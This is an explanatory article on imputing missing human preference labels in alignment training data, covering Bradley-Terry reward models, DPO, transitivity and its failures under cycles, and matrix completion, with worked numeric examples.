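# Imputing human preferences to fill gaps in alignment training data

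## Preference data, its gaps, and three ways of filling them

In statistics, imputation means filling in missing values with estimates based on the known ones. A census office imputes the income of a household that left the question blank, and a film service estimates how subscribers would rate films they have not watched. AI developers have a similar problem with human preferences. Alignment training, which fits a model's behaviour to what people want, relies heavily on records of which of two answers a person liked better, but people have judged only a tiny share of the possible pairs. An imputed label is a preference inferred from other data, either for a pair that nobody judged or for a person who was not asked.

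### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. To collect preferences, an annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks which is better, often on a scale that also records by how much. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice before training. Each such judgment, called a comparison, is strictly relative, so the annotator picks the less bad answer even when both are wrong.

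Training needs a number, and the usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has one score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance. A lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two points 88 percent.

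A reward model is a language model fitted with a small extra layer, so that it puts out a single score for a prompt and answer. Developers train it to make the recorded choices probable, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model already scores the chosen answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Nothing in the expression depends on where the label came from. Unless a developer deliberately gives it less weight, an imputed label moves the scores as much as a human one does.

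The policy is the AI model whose behaviour is in training. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting point, a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give the objective in compact form. With a factor $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, it reads

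$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$: the reference model's own probabilities, tilted towards answers with high scores.

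That solution also opens a shortcut. Solve it for the score, and $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences, so the shared term cancels and the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

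Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024), which aims to repair incomplete and corrupted preference data, uses DPO for its training runs. Standard DPO learns only from labelled pairs, so a developer who wants to train on more pairs needs labels for them.

### How few of the possible judgments exist

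A prompt with $n$ answers yields $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Nguyen and colleagues gathered 15 answers to a single request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which makes 105 pairs. Preference datasets seldom come near such coverage. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes each record in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, as one prompt, two answers and one human label. A more recent dataset, in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), has 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts. Nearly every prompt has one accepted answer, most have two or three rejected ones, and each pair sets an accepted answer against a rejected one. A prompt with one accepted and three rejected answers therefore has six possible pairs, but the dataset records only the three that include the accepted answer, so the order of the rejected answers is unknown.

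We call it a pair gap when nobody has judged a pair, and a person gap when somebody has judged it but a given person, who might have chosen differently, has not.

Person gaps are very large in the three public datasets that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt, so the average annotator saw less than 1 percent of the prompts. PRISM recruited 1,500 people for diversity, and the median person made 19 of its 27,172 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues built the third dataset, Community Alignment, partly to get more overlap between annotators, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 of its prompts. Its median annotator still made only 67 of 233,319 comparisons, or 0.03 percent.

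Few datasets have several judges per pair. MultiPref has four judgments on each of its 10,461 pairs, but they come from a pool of 227 annotators, so a table of annotators by pairs would be less than 2 percent full. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward modelling, used MultiPref but kept only one randomly chosen judgment per pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Most pairs of summaries in the Reddit TL;DR dataset have only one judge, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

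Much of this is because preference data are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate of $8 million for the preference data behind Meta's Llama 2. The data also go out of date. Each model writes in its own patterns, so developers want comparisons between answers from the current family of models, and each new model creates new pairs to judge.

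Some preferences are also missing because no model wrote the answer that would have revealed them. Zhang and colleagues give the example prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some users would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. They sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 models, and in 60 to 80 percent of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). Imputing every missing judgment about four secular answers would not reveal a preference for a religious one.

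### Three methods on one small table

Suppose five people judge answers to three prompts. The first prompt has answers A, B and C, the second has D and E, and the third has F and G. Within each prompt, the answers are lettered from shortest to longest. Each cell shows the answer that the person preferred, and a dash marks a missing judgment.

| | A or B | B or C | A or C | D or E | F or G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
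| Ana | A | B | – | D | – |
| Ben | A | B | – | D | – |
| Carla | A | B | – | D | – |
| Dev | B | C | – | E | – |
| Ema | B | C | – | – | – |

*Transitivity* fills the "A or C" column. It means that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Ana, Ben and Carla therefore get the label A, while Dev and Ema, who ranked the answers in the opposite order, get C. The rule needs a chain of judgments linking the two answers, so it doesn't help with F and G. It also fails when preferences form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

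*Matrix completion* fills Ema's empty cell under "D or E". It assumes that a few hidden factors generate the whole table. Here one factor, a taste for short or long answers, accounts for every entry. Ema has agreed with Dev on everything so far and Dev chose E, so her cell is filled with E. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to labels such as "offensive" or "polite". They arranged the data as a spreadsheet of texts and annotators and filled each annotator's blanks using the labels of people who had labelled similarly. The same mathematics can fill pair gaps in a table with answers along both sides, where each cell holds the chance that one answer beats the other. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 60 percent of their 105 comparisons were enough to recover the rest exactly. They had computed that table from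 scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, so it contained none of the inconsistency of real annotators.

*A trained reward model* can fill the last column, which neither of the other methods can do from this table, because it uses the text of the answers. Since three people in five chose the shorter answer, the model can learn to score shorter answers a little higher. Under Bradley-Terry, a 60 percent preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points. The model then scores F and G and labels F as preferred. Dev and Ema would probably have chosen G, but the model gives each answer only one score, so it can only produce one label for the whole group. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *CoPL* by giving each answer a separate score for each user and drawing on data from users who made similar choices. They tested it on 10,000 simulated users, each of whom had judged as few as 8 of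 25,993 pairs.

### Why a judgment is missing

How much we can trust any of these inferences depends on why the cell is empty. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Let $R=1$ if the dataset contains a judgment and $R=0$ if it doesn't, let $Y$ be what the judgment is or would have been, and let $X$ be everything observed.

Judgments are *missing completely at random* when the chance of being recorded does not depend on anything in the data, that is, when $P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1)$. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues showed each participant 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. A participant's choices on the other 40 prompts are missing only because of the draw.

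Judgments are *missing at random*, a confusing name for a weaker condition, when the chance that a judgment is missing may depend on the observed data but, given those data, not on the judgment itself: $P(R=1 \mid X, Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition for labelling on a budget. Its example is content moderation, where two AI models each assess the risk of a post and a human moderator can say which assessment is more plausible. Suppose the platform sends moderators mainly the posts on which the two assessments diverge. The judgments it collects are far from a random sample, but it chose the posts using only information available before any moderator looked.

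Judgments are *missing not at random* when their absence depends on what they would have been, even after accounting for everything observed. An annotator who skips a pair of answers because both are repellent creates such a gap, and so can cleaning a dataset. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair. The developers then dropped every pair that even one annotator had marked "Neither response is valid", as well as pairs on which the three closest judgments were still far apart. For the remaining pairs, they kept only the three judgments that agreed most. This may well make a cleaner training set, but it disproportionately removes pairs on which people disagreed, so anyone who imputes from the released labels is working from pairs on which people largely agreed.

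The recorded data alone cannot show whether judgments are missing at random or not at random, because telling the two apart would require the missing judgments. The difference matters most for matrix completion, whose standard guarantees assume that the observed cells are a random sample of all cells.

### Imputed labels and AI feedback

A cheaper way to label an unjudged pair is to ask a general language model which answer is better, which developers call AI feedback. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, an algorithm selects which pair of answers to label for each prompt, and a large language model then scores both on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The label depends mainly on the judge model's earlier training and the instructions in its prompt. No person judges the pair, and the label need not draw on human judgments of other pairs in the dataset.

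In the strict sense, an imputed label depends on the human judgments in the dataset it completes, which distinguishes it from AI feedback. If we reversed every human choice in the table above and filled the gaps again, transitivity and matrix completion would give the opposite labels, and a reward model retrained on the reversed choices should lean towards G. A general AI judge that never saw the table would give the same labels as before. In a wider sense, people also call the judge's labels imputed, because they too fill cells that no person filled.

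In practice, methods on each side of this distinction can have features of the other. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, one language model writes a profile of a user from that user's known ratings, and a second uses the profile to judge items the user never rated. The labels depend on both the user's own choices and what the two models learned in training. Nguyen and colleagues complete their table by strict imputation, but they start from GPT-4's ratings, used in place of human ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* includes a dataset in which several reward models serve as annotators, each with a vote.

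Even a reward model trained only on human comparisons is a borderline case, because it starts as a language model. The further a new pair is from anything the annotators saw, the more its label probably depends on that earlier training. Lambert reports that the balance of human and AI preference data in the leading models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

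## What transitivity implies about pairs nobody compared

Transitivity is most often used during data collection, where it is seldom called imputation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and OpenAI recorded every pair in the ranking as a comparison, so four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. Ranking theorists call this step rank-breaking. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) illustrates it with the ranking b, a, c, d, which breaks into b over a, b over c, b over d, a over c, a over d and c over d.

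A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The 8 pairs of neighbours fix the whole order, and the other 28 follow by transitivity. Inferring those 28 is a mild kind of imputation, because the annotator could see all nine answers and may have compared some of these pairs directly, though the dataset doesn't show which.

OpenAI found that the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers can't be treated as 36 separate judgments. When it shuffled the pairs into the dataset as independent items, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing their loss by the number of pairs. Without the division, as Lambert points out, prompts with more answers would dominate training. A ranking of nine would carry six times the weight of a ranking of four. To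 get independent comparisons, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) breaks each ranking into pairs that share no items, which leaves only four comparisons from a ranking of nine.

A newer interface, described in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), gets extra comparisons from groups. Users sort clips of a simulated robot into two groups and choose the group closer to the behaviour they want. For groups of $m$ and $n$ clips, the software records $\max(m,n)$ comparisons, drawn so that every clip appears at least once. One verdict on groups of five and three becomes five comparisons. Ten experts produced 86.7 percent more preferences this way than with ordinary pairwise judging in the same 21 minutes. But unless each group held a single clip, the user had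 not judged the recorded pairs individually. The software applied the group verdict to each pair it drew, which assumes that the verdict holds for all of them.

The implied pairs were no less accurate. Measured against the task's known reward, 10.8 percent were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent in pairwise judging. But each implied pair seems to have been less useful for training. In simulations that held the number of preferences equal, robots trained on group comparisons chosen by an algorithm performed worse than those trained on ordinary pairs. Without that limit, they had performed at least as well on average. The loss did not appear when a simulated user picked groups that covered the whole range from bad to good. When the researchers recorded all $m \times n$ pairs instead, training often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

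### Closing a chain

When comparisons arrive one at a time, a short program can find the implied ones. The transitive closure of a set of preferences is the set itself plus every preference that some chain in it implies. The standard method, Warshall's algorithm, works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row and one column per answer. Mark row $i$, column $j$ if the annotator preferred $i$ to $j$.
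2. Pick an answer $k$ as go-between. Wherever the table has a mark for $i$ over $k$ and another for $k$ over $j$, add a mark for $i$ over $j$.
3. Repeat until every answer has served once as go-between. The added marks are the implied labels.
4. Look along the diagonal. A mark for an answer over itself means that the answer lies on a cycle.

One round is enough because, after the program has tried the first few answers as go-betweens, the table already contains every preference implied by chains through those answers. For 15 answers, the program makes at most 3,375 checks.

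The last step matters because a single cycle can ruin the result. *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains* (2025) gives an example with four wines, in which Arneis is preferred to Barolo, Barolo to Sbarbata, Sbarbata to Molinara, and Molinara to Arneis. The transitive closure of these preferences ranks every wine above every other wine and above itself. A cautious approach would discard the implied labels among answers on the same cycle and keep the rest.

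How many preferences transitivity adds depends on which pairs were compared. Eight comparisons that link nine answers in a single chain imply 28 more. Transitivity adds nothing to HH-RLHF, which has two answers per prompt. It also adds nothing to a dataset that compares one accepted answer with three rejected ones, because all three comparisons have the same winner and so don't form a chain. Much public preference data has one of these two formats, so transitivity alone leaves most of its gaps unfilled.

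Even a correct implied label can do harm if the training objective handles it badly. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows this for IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for the same fixed score gap on every labelled pair. If the target gap is one point, training on A over B and B over C puts A two points above C. Adding the implied label, A over C, with the same one-point target reduces that lead to 1.33 points, the best fit to all three labels, even though the new label favours A. In a chain of nine answers, adding every implied label shrinks the distance from top to bottom from 8 points to 1.8. A version of DPO with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model showed no visible change in the three-answer test.

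*Beyond Pairs* (2026) avoids having to list pairs. Its method, GraphDPO, sorts the answers to a prompt into tiers and contrasts each answer with all the worse ones at once. The paper's stated motivation, that ordinary DPO ignores transitivity, is only partly right, because DPO gives every answer an implicit score and ranking by score is always transitive. A graph can change how many of the available pairs training uses and how much weight each answer gets.

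### How likely the implied preference is

People are not perfectly consistent, so an implied preference is really a probability. Write $p_{AB}$ for the chance that a judgment favours A over B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both above one half. Three assumptions of increasing strength then say something about A and C:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity:* $p_{AC} > \tfrac{1}{2}$.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity:* $p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$.
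- *Bradley-Terry:* $\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$.

The Bradley-Terry rule holds because the log-odds of a preference are the difference between two scores, and the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. This means the odds multiply. If 70 percent favour A over B and 70 percent favour B over C, the odds are 7 to 3 each time and their product is 49 to 9, so $p_{AC}$ is 0.845. For the same figures, weak transitivity implies only that $p_{AC}$ is more than 0.5, and strong transitivity implies that it is at least 0.7.

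Real shares often satisfy the weak form but not the stronger ones. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) checked every set of three items in part of a dataset of people's sushi rankings. All satisfied weak transitivity, but only 69 percent satisfied the strong form (77 percent in the full dataset). Some failures may be sampling noise in close contests. Any that aren't noise rule out Bradley-Terry for those items, since Bradley-Terry implies the strong form.

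Long chains produce very confident predictions. *Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion* (Koyuncu, Nouri and Providence, 2026) gives an example in which five items form a chain with odds of 3, 5, 2 and 4. No single link is stronger than 83 percent, but multiplying the odds gives 120 to 1 for the first item over the last, a probability of 99.2 percent. When the data also contain a direct judgment that disagrees with the chain, a fitting procedure has to compromise. In another example from the paper, the two links have ratios of 3 and 2, which imply 6, but the direct ratio is 4. The fitted weights give a ratio of about 4.6.

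The uncertainty also accumulates. Suppose 20 people judge each link in the 70 percent example and 14 of them favour the first answer each time. The prediction for A over C is still 0.845, but an approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.58 to 0.95. With one vote per pair, as in most preference datasets, there are no shares to multiply, so a developer can only use the direction of the votes.

### An implied label and a fresh vote

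Following the direction of single votes works better than one might expect. Assume that Bradley-Terry holds and that one vote on A and B and another on B and C are independent, with $p = p_{AB}$ and $q = p_{BC}$. With probability $pq$ the votes read A over B and B over C, which implies A over C. With probability $(1-p)(1-q)$ they run the opposite way and imply C over A. Otherwise B wins both or loses both, and there is no chain. Among the cases that do form a chain, the implied label favours A with probability

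$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)} = \frac{\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}}{1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}} = p_{AC}$$

The last step uses the rule that odds multiply. With $p = q = 0.7$, a chain forms 58 percent of the time, and the implied label favours A in 0.49/0.58 of those cases, or 84.5 percent. A fresh vote on A and C would favour A exactly as often, so no one could tell from the labels alone which were implied and which came from people.

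Even so, the implied label adds no information, because the two votes already in the dataset determine it, whatever the true scores are. It multiplies the likelihood by one, whereas a new vote for A multiplies it by $p_{AC}$, which depends on the scores and so helps to estimate them.

Counting an implied preference as a new observation makes the error bars too small. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, another 100 compare B with C, and 70 in each group prefer the first answer. If each vote from one group is matched at random with a vote from the other, on average 49 of the 100 matches imply A over C, 9 imply C over A, and 42 imply nothing. Adding the 58 implied labels to the data doesn't change the fitted scores, because Bradley-Terry already predicts that split. But the standard error of the gap between A and C falls from 0.31 to 0.24, as if 58 more people had compared them. A developer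 who sends annotators wherever the uncertainty is greatest would then pass over a pair that nobody has judged.

Duplicated evidence affects a neural reward model much like extra passes over the same data, which is how OpenAI's model came to overfit. When nine answers are ranked by a chain of comparisons, a comparison near the middle supports 20 of the 36 pairs, so one careless mistake there can also affect many labels.

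One kind of model can learn something from implied labels, the kind that reads two answers side by side and outputs a probability. It has no built-in transitivity, so training on implied labels pushes it towards transitive predictions. It learns the developer's assumption about how preferences behave.

### Three consistent people, one inconsistent group

The derivation above treats all votes as if they came from one noisy judge, but people often disagree because they have different, consistent preferences. In the five-person table in the previous section, Ana, Ben and Carla always prefer the shorter answer, while Dev and Ema always prefer the longer one. Sixty percent favour A over B and 60 percent favour B over C, so the log-odds rule predicts that 69 percent will favour A over C. The actual figure is 60 percent, because the same three people are in the majority each time. Bradley-Terry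 treats the split as noise, which should matter less as the gap between the answers widens, but a difference in taste persists.

Here the rule at least picks the right winner. With three people and three tastes it can fail completely:

| Ranking, best first | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1: A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Person 2: B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Person 3: C, A, B | A | C | C |
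| Share for the first-named answer | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose nobody has compared A and C. The pooled votes favour A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1. The rule multiplies these to get 4 to 1 and predicts that 80 percent prefer A to C, but two of the three people prefer C. Each person's preferences are transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle (the Condorcet paradox), which violates even weak stochastic transitivity.

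If the developer had collected the missing votes, Bradley-Terry would have given all three answers the same score, by symmetry, and predicted 50 percent for every pair. Those predictions would still have been wrong, but harmless. When the rule fills the gap instead, A's score is 0.69 above B's and 1.39 above C's. A policy trained on those scores with a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, starting from a model that gives each answer equally often, will produce A 99.9 percent of the time.

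Closing chains separately for each person avoids false labels here, but pooling those labels can misrepresent the group. Only person 1's first two votes form a chain, and the label they imply, A over C, is correct for person 1. Persons 2 and 3 get no label, because B won both of person 2's comparisons and lost both of person 3's. If the developer pools the labels, 100 percent of those for this pair favour A. The people whose votes form chains may not resemble everyone else, so an implied label is safest as a statement about the person whose votes produced it.

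In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of three-person example to argue that Bradley-Terry wastes data, because making the assumption valid would require discarding all but one person's judgments.

How much this matters depends on how often preferences form a cycle. If three people rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce one, or 5.6 percent. The sushi data had none. But an AI model can produce very many answers to a prompt, and *REBEL* (2024) notes that the probability of a cycle somewhere rises sharply with the number of options. It adds that even one person can produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different features. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built artificial cycles this way, with A beating B on honesty, B beating C on helpfulness and C beating A on honesty. AI judges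 also produce cycles, at rates that differed threefold between models in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026).

### Models that allow cycles

The simplest way to accommodate a cycle is to give up scores and train a model that takes in both answers and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent any pattern, but comparing $K$ answers takes on the order of $K^2$ evaluations. The General Preference Model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposed, is cheaper. It gives each answer a short list of numbers, $v$, and computes the log-odds of $y$ over $y'$ as

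$$s(y, y') = v_y^{\top} W v_{y'}, \qquad W^{\top} = -W$$

The condition on the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping the answers flips the sign of the log-odds. If each answer has two numbers, it can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. The log-odds are then the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. If three arrows of length one are 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next 70 percent of the time, and the last beats the first at the same rate. Slightly shorter arrows reproduce the two-thirds majorities of the three-person example exactly.

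The same picture exposes a weakness. An arrow beats only the arrows within a half-turn on one side of it, and three arrows spread evenly around the circle never fit into a half-turn. No fourth answer in the plane can beat all three, even if everybody prefers it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions solve this case, but that for any fixed number of dimensions some cycle remains that leaves no room for a clear winner. Their alternative adds an ordinary score back in:

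$$s(y, y') = \underbrace{r(y) - r(y')}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{v_y^{\top} W v_{y'}}_{\text{cycle}}$$

An answer preferred to all the others now gets a high $r$. On artificial data with three answers that beat each other in a cycle and a fourth that beats all three, this hybrid learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the General Preference Model.

The hybrid's gains are small on RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers. With a small base model, the hybrid averaged 57.6 percent, compared with 55.9 for Bradley-Terry and 56.4 for the best General Preference Model. With a larger base model, it scored 71.0, compared with 70.1 for both alternatives. Differences of this size may come from incidental design choices, since removing a constraint that the theory relies on raised the average to 71.3 in one configuration of the larger model.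 The test is also poorly suited to finding cycles, because it assumes that one of the four answers is best.

A model of cyclic preferences doesn't settle what to train the policy towards when no answer is best. Nash learning from human feedback treats this as a game between two policies and looks for one whose answers people prefer to any rival's at least half the time. In the three-person example, that policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. In a text-summarising experiment reported by Zeng and colleagues, a model trained this way won 59.8 percent of comparisons against the same model trained with ordinary RLHF. The optimisation is harder, though, because the policy has to improve against an opponent that is also improving.

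Koriyama and Liang replace the game with a random walk. The walk moves from one answer to another with a probability that rises with people's preference for the new answer, and the policy is the walk's long-run distribution over answers. They prove that if preferences fit a single score, both the walk and the game produce the ordinary RLHF policy, so allowing for cycles in that case takes extra computation but doesn't change the result. When the cyclic part of preferences is small, the first round of either method is nearly the same as RLHF with each answer's average preference as its reward. The cyclic part first affects the policy in the second round, and later rounds add little.

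None of these methods can fill the gap between A and C as a chain does without giving up what makes it general. If any pattern is possible, votes on A and B and on B and C give no information about A and C. For 15 answers, Bradley-Terry describes all 105 pairs with 14 independent score differences, so 14 well-placed comparisons connect everything. An unrestricted preference model has 105 unknowns and needs data on every pair, unless it can generalise from the text of the answers. The General Preference Model with two numbers per answer lies in between, with 30 unknowns. It can infer unseen pairs from seen ones while still allowing some cycles because it assumes, as matrix completion does, that a few hidden numbers per answer generate the whole table.

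## When matrix completion can recover missing preferences

Matrix completion relies on a table having low rank, which means that every column can be built by scaling and adding a few basic columns. Such a table has far fewer free numbers than cells, so a modest share of the cells can determine the rest. Preference data can go into a table of answers against answers, which has pair gaps, or a table of people against pairs, which has person gaps. The two tables differ in the argument for low rank and in how much data developers usually have.

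### Answers against answers

Take one prompt, list its answers along both sides of a table, and let each cell hold the log-odds that people prefer the row's answer to the column's. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds are the difference between two scores. If answers A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, the table is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
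| C | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Column D contains the scores themselves, and every other column is column D minus a constant. The scores and a column of ones are therefore enough to build the whole table, however many answers it has. With $\mathbf{r}$ for the column of scores and $\mathbf{1}$ for the column of ones,

$$L = \mathbf{r}\mathbf{1}^{\top} - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{r}^{\top},$$

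which has rank 2 (or 0 if all the scores are equal). The conversion to log-odds is essential. A table of the raw percentages has full rank whenever the scores all differ, so an algorithm looking for a low-rank pattern would not find one.

Rank 2 is a weaker assumption than Bradley-Terry. Nguyen and colleagues write the general rank-2 form as $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top} - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{u}^{\top}$, and Bradley-Terry is the case in which all entries of one of the two vectors are equal. The General Preference Model with two numbers per answer also has this form, so a rank-2 table can contain cycles. Recovering a table under the weaker assumption takes more data. For 15 answers, that model has 30 numbers, three of which are redundant, so an algorithm that assumes only the rank needs at least 27 pairs, while one that fits Bradley-Terry scores can work with as few as 14.

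When each answer really has one score, fitting the scores directly works well. Koyuncu and colleagues compared a plain least-squares fit with a neural network on artificial tables and found them about equally accurate. Both made fairly large errors with 1 percent of the comparisons but recovered the ranking almost perfectly with 5 percent.

### People against pairs

In the other table, each row is a person and each column is a pair of answers. Low rank here means that a few tastes explain everyone's choices. Each person has a short list of numbers, one for each taste, and each pair has a matching list for how its two answers differ on those tastes. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the log-odds that the person prefers one answer to the other. Breaking a table down into such lists is called factorization.

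Suppose two factors generate the following log-odds, where a positive number means that the person leans towards the first answer:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dev | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Ema | −0.5 | 1 | ? | ? |

Ema's two known cells equal one quarter of Ana's plus three quarters of Dev's, since 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for pair 1 and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for pair 2. Dev's cells get more weight because Ema's known preferences are closer to Dev's. In a table of rank 2, the same weights must work in every column, so we can fill in Ema's missing cells without knowing what the two factors are. The missing values are 0.5 and −1.5, which give a 62 percent chance that Ema prefers the first answer in pair 3 and an 18 percent chance in pair 4.

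If Ema had judged only pair 2, on which Ana and Dev agree, many sets of weights would fit her judgment, and her value for pair 4 could be anything. Determining a person's weights takes at least as many informative judgments as there are factors, and pairs on which everyone agrees don't help.

Real cells hold single votes rather than log-odds, so software has to search for the lists that make the recorded votes most probable. The search takes less work if each answer has a list, instead of each pair. Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser (2025), in *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data*, proved that for this model a standard search converges quickly even if each person has compared only a few pairs. The proof assumes that the search starts close to the right solution and that each observation is the exact probability of a choice, not the choice itself. Their simulations suggest that the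 starting point may not matter much. The lack of noise is a more serious limitation, because a single vote gives much less information than a probability.

The table also requires a record of who cast each vote. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no method can reliably learn which answers have the highest average reward across different types of people. For example, one population might have 60 percent of people who prefer A by 2 points and 40 percent who prefer B by 5, while in another everyone prefers A by 0.125 points. Under Bradley-Terry, both populations choose A 53 percent of the time, so their pooled votes look the same. But in the first population, B has a higher average reward than A, by 0.8 points.

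### What the classical guarantee requires

*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) gives the best-known guarantee, and introduces the problem with a survey that people have only partly filled out. Among the tables that agree with every known cell, it picks the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. These measure how strongly each factor contributes. The more natural choice would be the table with the lowest rank, meaning the fewest factors, but the known exact algorithms for finding it are too slow to be practical, whereas computers can minimise the nuclear norm efficiently.

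They proved that for an $n \times n$ table of rank $r$, this recovers every missing cell exactly, with very high probability, if the number of known cells $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge C\, n^{1.2}\, r \log n$$

for some constant $C$, provided the rank is not too large. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, later brought the requirement down to the number of free numbers in the table times the square of a logarithm. There isn't much room below that. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) gives a minimum of $2nr - r^2$ cells, which is simply the number of free numbers, and under reasonable assumptions the minimum grows like $nr \log n$.

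Matrix completion can work from a small share of the cells only when the table is large. If $C$ were 1, the 2008 formula would require about 55,000 of the million cells (5.5 percent) in a rank-2 table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. With 15 rows and 15 columns, it would require 140 of the 225 cells (62 percent). Most prompts in preference datasets have far fewer than 15 answers.

The guarantee has three conditions:

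- *Low rank.* A few factors must generate the table. Candès and Recht's theorem covers tables for which this is exactly true and whose known cells contain no noise.
- *Spread-out information.* No row or column may carry a factor almost alone. Candès and Recht's example is a table of zeros with a single 1 in the corner. It has rank 1, but someone who sees a random 90 percent of its cells will see only zeros one time in ten. A prompt with fourteen equally good answers and one terrible one comes close to this, because every log-odds outside the terrible answer's row and column is zero.
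- *Cells observed at random.* The theorem assumes that every set of $m$ cells is equally likely to be the known one. If a whole row is empty, no method can fill it, because the data contain nothing about that row's factors.

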